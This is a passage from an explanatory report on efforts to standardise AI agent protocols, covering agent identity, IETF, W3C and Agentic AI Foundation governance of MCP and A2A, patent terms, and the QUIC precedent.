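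### Whose identity an agent has

Participants in the group's discussions have disagreed about what an agent's identity is for. In August 2025, Chang argued in *Agent Identity, Authorization, and Encrypted Communication* that an agent generally has no identity of its own and uses that of the person it serves. If Alice's agent books a hotel, it does so as Alice. She can give it permission once to look up rooms and prices, but should approve each booking and payment herself. Chang made an exception for audits, where the software or its vendor may need an identity so that investigators can tell which agent sent a request. Chang also acknowledged that ways to express permissions with DIDs "are not yet well-developed". For example, a credential can state that someone works for a company, but is cumbersome for granting 30 minutes' access to a file.

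Alan Karp (2025) praised the article on the group's mailing list but saw identity as a way to establish who is responsible. A customer who calls a shop's helpline needs to know that the person answering can speak for the shop. Knowing that his name is Bob helps little, and he may not even work for the shop directly. Karp thought a stable identity would suit AI agents even less, since operators start and stop them on demand and the same copy may answer a question differently the next day. He suggested identifying an agent by a fingerprint of its context, which would change as the agent worked but would show whether a restarted agent was the same one.

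The IETF proponents took a different view from Chang's. Their proposed charter says that agents may need authentication separate from their users', so that a service can cut off an agent without cutting off its user, or give the agent fewer permissions. In Vienna, however, Naveed Ihsanullah raised a concern close to Karp's. Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, and that an audit is only worthwhile if it can establish who was responsible for the agent. A session identifier or a DID is not enough for that unless it can be traced to an accountable owner.

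By mid-2026 the W3C group was considering alternatives to its original identity method. Chang (2026) reported that the June meeting discussed a plan for working with OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. On 29 July, according to a later summary by Chang (2026), the group discussed supporting several kinds of DID. One participant, George, proposed defining what any identifier must provide, so that the protocol could also accept systems that don't use DIDs. Another, Roy, asked whether the identity section needed updating.

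The group planned to finalise its protocol and use-case documents in its first year, but in July its W3C page still listed them as drafts. The white paper mentions reference implementations of the identity method for common programming languages, and at the July meeting a participant named Sean demonstrated an agent client that works across several devices with end-to-end encryption. Discussion has increased since then, with W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives* showing 11 messages in September, 132 in October and 74 in November.

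### How the designs fit together

An agent could use both designs on the same trip. The W3C group's files would help it find the hotel's agent and prove its own identity, and the agentproto layer would let it cancel the room while the airline carried on. The designs overlap most clearly in the supporting work on how agents find each other. DAWN is considering using the internet's domain name system for this, whereas the W3C group has agents read a list from a website. A company might end up publishing the same information in both forms.

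The designs also differ in where they put information about the traveller. In the W3C draft, the user's agent collects what it needs from other agents' pages, makes its plan locally and calls the interfaces it has chosen, so the hotel only needs to see its own booking. The agentproto proponents want the parties to pass context to each other, which makes it easier to coordinate changes but could show the hotel more than it needs. In Vienna, Justin Richer said not every part of the system should know everything. Jennings suggested splitting the context into parts with separate permissions for each agent, which could let the hotel see the dates of the trip without the rest of the traveller's calendar.

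## The argument over open bodies and industry foundations

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry foundation, now hosts the main protocols for connecting agents to tools (MCP) and to each other (A2A). A2A joined MCP there on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Supporters of the IETF's agent work argue that at least some of the rules belong in an open standards body instead. In some ways, the two kinds of organisation differ less than their names suggest.

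### How each body makes decisions

| | IETF | W3C | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone, as an individual | Members and invited experts in working groups; anyone in community groups | Anyone may contribute to MCP; only organisations may join the foundation |
| Who pays | Meeting participants, sponsors and the Internet Society | Member organisations, according to revenue and country; community groups are free | Companies, from $5,000 to $370,000; approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free |
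| Who makes the final technical decision | Chairs judge consensus and the IESG approves; participants can appeal | Working groups seek consensus and members review the result; a council settles formal objections | MCP's two lead maintainers can veto any decision |
| Patents | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but need not license them free | Working group participants commit to royalty-free licences; community group contributors license their own contributions | Contributors license the patents that their own contributions need |
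| Speed | Usually years to a standard; changes need a new RFC | Usually years to a Recommendation | MCP plans a release every six months |

Companies get seats in the Agentic AI Foundation according to what they pay. On the foundation's price list, Platinum membership costs $350,000 for a company already in the Linux Foundation and guarantees a place on the governing board. The foundation limits this tier to eight members and marks it "Not Available". Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a representative to a shared seat, while non-profits and universities that join free have no vote. The board sets strategy. It also appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to review proposals for new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs the board and works at Amazon Web Services.

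These payments do not buy control over the text of MCP. Under the project's rules, individuals hold the technical roles and no company has a reserved seat. The core maintainers vote on changes, and two of them, the lead maintainers, can veto any decision. The leads also appoint and remove the other core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to these rules, which then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

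Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work at Anthropic. In April, the project announced that Den Delimarsky would join David Soria Parra as a lead maintainer and that Clare Liguori of AWS would become a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a core maintainer. Employees of several rival companies therefore vote on MCP, but two Anthropic employees can overrule them. MCP's *Contributor Ladder* says the leads should step in only on contested governance decisions or when the core maintainers cannot agree, but the leads hold the role for life.

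A2A used a different model, at least before it moved. According to an Agent2Agent governance page, eight companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Salesforce, each held a seat on A2A's steering committee in March 2026.

Nobody at the IETF has the authority of a lead maintainer. A participant who thinks the chairs misjudged consensus can appeal to the IESG and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. IESG members serve two-year terms and are chosen by a committee whose voting members are volunteers drawn by lot.

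The IETF gives implementers less patent protection than either alternative, because a company can contribute a technique, disclose its patent and still charge for a licence. The W3C's royalty-free commitment is the strongest of the three, but it applies in full only to working groups, so it does not yet fully cover the AI Agent Protocol Community Group's drafts. MCP uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a patent licence from each contributor. Apache 2.0 was designed for software, so it is less clear how far it protects someone who writes a new program from the specification. None of these terms binds a patent holder who never took part.

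Within a day of the foundation's launch in December 2025, Melvin Carvalho criticized its prices on a W3C mailing list, writing that it looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied in *Agentic AI Foundation* with a link to the W3C's own fees and said that such fees mostly pay administrative and management staff. The foundation and the W3C both charge companies for formal influence and let people contribute to some technical work without paying.

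### The case for open bodies

Jennings made the general case for standards organisations on the IETF's blog in January, describing it as his personal opinion. He wrote that a standards organisation gathers many people's views and looks for a solution that suits many uses and several vendors, and that the result usually spreads further than one vendor's work. But he was comparing standards organisations with a single vendor, and the foundation's members include most of the large AI and cloud companies. His argument applies better to MCP, where one company's employees make the final decisions, than to A2A.

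*Problem Space Analysis of AI Agent Protocols in IETF* (Yao and Sarker, 2026), written by employees of China Mobile and Nokia, makes a more technical case. It compares MCP and A2A with the needs of agents that meet across the open internet. To read an A2A agent's description, another agent must already know its address. A2A has no detailed procedure for resuming a response after a connection drops. A user cannot give an agent permission to read one task but not another, and there is no standard way to limit or withdraw authority that one agent passes to the next. Yao and Sarker concluded that an open standards body should deal with such gaps to ensure global interoperability. Their list shows that the protocols need more work, but it does not explain why the people who maintain them couldn't do it.

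Security review is a stronger reason. According to the IETF minutes from Vienna, Jennings wanted security well beyond current practice and cited the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there. Nalley acknowledged a security problem in MCP. It has to connect programs that have not registered with each other in advance, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers are working on remedies, and reviewers with no stake in its success may notice flaws that the maintainers miss.

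Open meetings also give a voice to people who neither build nor sell agents, which is probably the best argument for having an open body set rules that affect the whole web. In the Web Bot Auth debates, the BBC could explain what a publisher needs, and critics could object on behalf of small and anonymous bots that large sites might shut out. A consumer group can join the foundation for free but cannot vote. It could comment on MCP as an ordinary contributor, but the maintainers would still make the final decision.

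### The case for foundations

Developers already use the foundation's protocols on a large scale. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. One developer's automated systems can download a kit many times, so the number of users is far smaller. The number of organisations supporting A2A grew from about 50 to more than 150 in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Support can mean little more than a public endorsement, but some companies have built A2A into products. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, with the agents inside apps.

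Santosh Pallagatti asked in Vienna why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on an IETF layer. The IETF has traditionally prized "rough consensus and running code", and most of the running code for agent protocols is outside the IETF. Krishnan's request for the session named only one open-source project that implemented the proposed work, and it came from Alibaba. Dan Druta advised the proponents to add something to the charter to calm fears that companies would have to replace what they had.

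Grace Rachmany questioned whether there was a problem to solve yet, and suggested that the fragmentation proponents warned of might simply be early experimentation. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol supports this view, since it merged into A2A in August 2025 without help from the IETF. Suhas Nandakumar, however, described dozens of agent frameworks that each have their own transport and need custom code to connect. Both can be right if developers are settling on a few message formats while the layers underneath still vary. Rachmany also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework.

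MCP can change quickly. The July release was its fifth in less than two years. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) commits the project to releases every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. The maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before each release, and proposals that miss the deadline have to wait for the next release.

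Yao and Sarker's analysis shows how hard it is to keep up with MCP from outside. They described the November 2025 version as keeping state within each connection, but the July release dropped protocol-level sessions before their draft expired in September. They also noted that MCP lacked support for moving large files and verifying them with a digest. In November, after about a month of work, an MCP working group published a draft extension that sends large files directly to storage and allows for such a digest. The extension is experimental and has no reference implementation yet.

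Fast revision also makes more work for people who build on the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy on removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. The new policy gives developers at least 12 months' notice. A hotel that runs an MCP server would still have to check for changes twice a year, whereas the text of a published RFC does not change and a successor normally takes years.

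Foundation supporters also point out that outsiders can contribute. Anyone can report a problem or join a discussion about MCP. To propose changes directly in the specification's repository, a contributor needs project membership, which is separate from paid membership of the foundation and requires two to three months of activity, at least one accepted contribution and the backing of existing participants. But Pineda (2026), in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's own site, admitted that paying members who wanted to contribute had found the path "foggy".

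Nalley's example of neutral governance is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code support it. This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on MCP but weaker evidence that the foundation contributed, because the extension came out only seven weeks after the foundation's launch and built on earlier work by OpenAI and volunteers.

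### Whose employees write the drafts

Companies also pay most of the people who write the IETF's agent drafts. The Web Bot Auth signing draft has two authors, one at Cloudflare and one at Google. Of agentproto's nine proponents, three work at Huawei, two at Cisco, and one each at Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. The ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, was at Five9 when the work began. Employees of China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud also wrote *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao and Liu, 2026), which presents a competing view of the whole field. Cisco hosted the Vienna meeting.

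The IETF treats all participants as individuals, as MCP does its maintainers. In both, an employer can pay someone to spend months on a specification, which few independent participants can afford. But company employees at the IETF still have to persuade others. The agentproto proponents lost the Vienna poll on their scope, even though most people in the room thought the IETF was the right venue.

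The companies also sell different things. Agentproto's proponents come mainly from network operators, equipment makers and Alibaba, while AI developers and cloud companies lead the foundation. Network companies have reason to value a session layer that controls how traffic moves, and AI companies have reason to keep the protocols close to their products. These interests help explain why the two sides disagree about which layer needs a standard, though they do not make either side's technical arguments wrong.

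Several companies have a stake in both venues. Cloudflare and Google were among the foundation's eight founding Platinum members, and Huawei is a Gold member. Cisco had a seat on A2A's steering committee while Cisco employees were promoting agentproto.

### The QUIC precedent

QUIC, the transport protocol on which agentproto's proponents want to build, also began inside one company. Google announced it in 2013 and tested it between its Chrome browser and its own servers, so it could try changes on a large scale without waiting for anyone else. Google's engineers submitted drafts to the IETF in 2015, and a working group formed the following year. In 2017 Google's engineers estimated that QUIC carried about 7% of internet traffic. The IETF published the standard, RFC 9000, in May 2021, and HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that uses QUIC, in June 2022.

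The working group replaced Google's own encryption scheme with TLS 1.3, the IETF's standard, and encrypted more of the information at the start of each packet so that network equipment could read and interfere with less of it. It also separated the general transport from the parts specific to web pages, which made QUIC easier to use for other purposes, including the Media over QUIC work that interests agentproto's proponents. The new version was incompatible with Google's, so Google had to move its browser and servers to it.

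Other companies helped shape the result. The editors of RFC 9000 worked at Fastly and Mozilla when it came out. Facebook reported in October 2020, before the standard was final, that QUIC and HTTP/3 carried more than three-quarters of its internet traffic. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Cloudflare also adopted the IETF version.

QUIC is good evidence that open review can improve a working protocol and widen its use. But Google chose to submit its own design, and its users could keep the old version during the six years from the first drafts to the standard. Agentproto's proponents do not control MCP or A2A, and they are asking those projects to adopt a layer that nobody has deployed widely. A closer parallel would be for the foundation to bring MCP or A2A to the IETF once the design had settled. At its new pace, MCP would publish about 12 versions in six years, so standardising all of it now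 would probably freeze parts that its developers still want to change.

### Dividing the work

Most of the agentproto proponents want the IETF to supply parts that the foundation's projects can use. Krishnan calls these parts "building blocks" in the request and says several proponents have worked closely with the projects to gather requirements. In their slides for Vienna, the chairs state that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. The charter discussed there was less ambitious than the earlier proposal, as it no longer included the separate A2A-based protocol that Raggett had reported in January.

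MCP already depends on IETF standards for authorisation. It uses OAuth, and Delimarsky added RFC 8707, which lets a program specify which service an access token is for. This makes it harder for one service to misuse a token meant for another. The MCP project could use these standards without designing its own method or handing MCP over to the IETF.

Some comments suggest interest in closer cooperation. Dapeng Liu took the charter edit from the MCP side as a sign of willingness to work with the IETF, although the edit doesn't commit MCP to using the result. Sam Betts said that the foundation was working on a taxonomy of agent terms and hoped the IETF group would adopt it. Even Rachmany, who doubted that the IETF should define frameworks, thought sessions and context were clearly within its remit.

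The boundary is harder to draw for identity and audit. The foundation has working groups on "identity and trust" and "observability and traceability", and much of their work overlaps with that of the IETF's WIMSE and OAuth groups and the AUDIT proposal. Flanagan also lists the OpenID Foundation, OASIS and the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm among the bodies working on AI. Not everyone accepts OAuth as the common basis. Kathleen Moriarty told the Vienna chat that it had proved a poor fit and that people had proposed alternatives.

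A sensible division of the work would depend on who has to rely on each part. A payment service that has never dealt with a traveller's agent needs a stable way to check who authorised a charge, and the IETF's slower process and wider review suit that job. The format a hotel uses to describe its booking tools to an AI model can change more often, if MCP's maintainers give the hotel enough notice.
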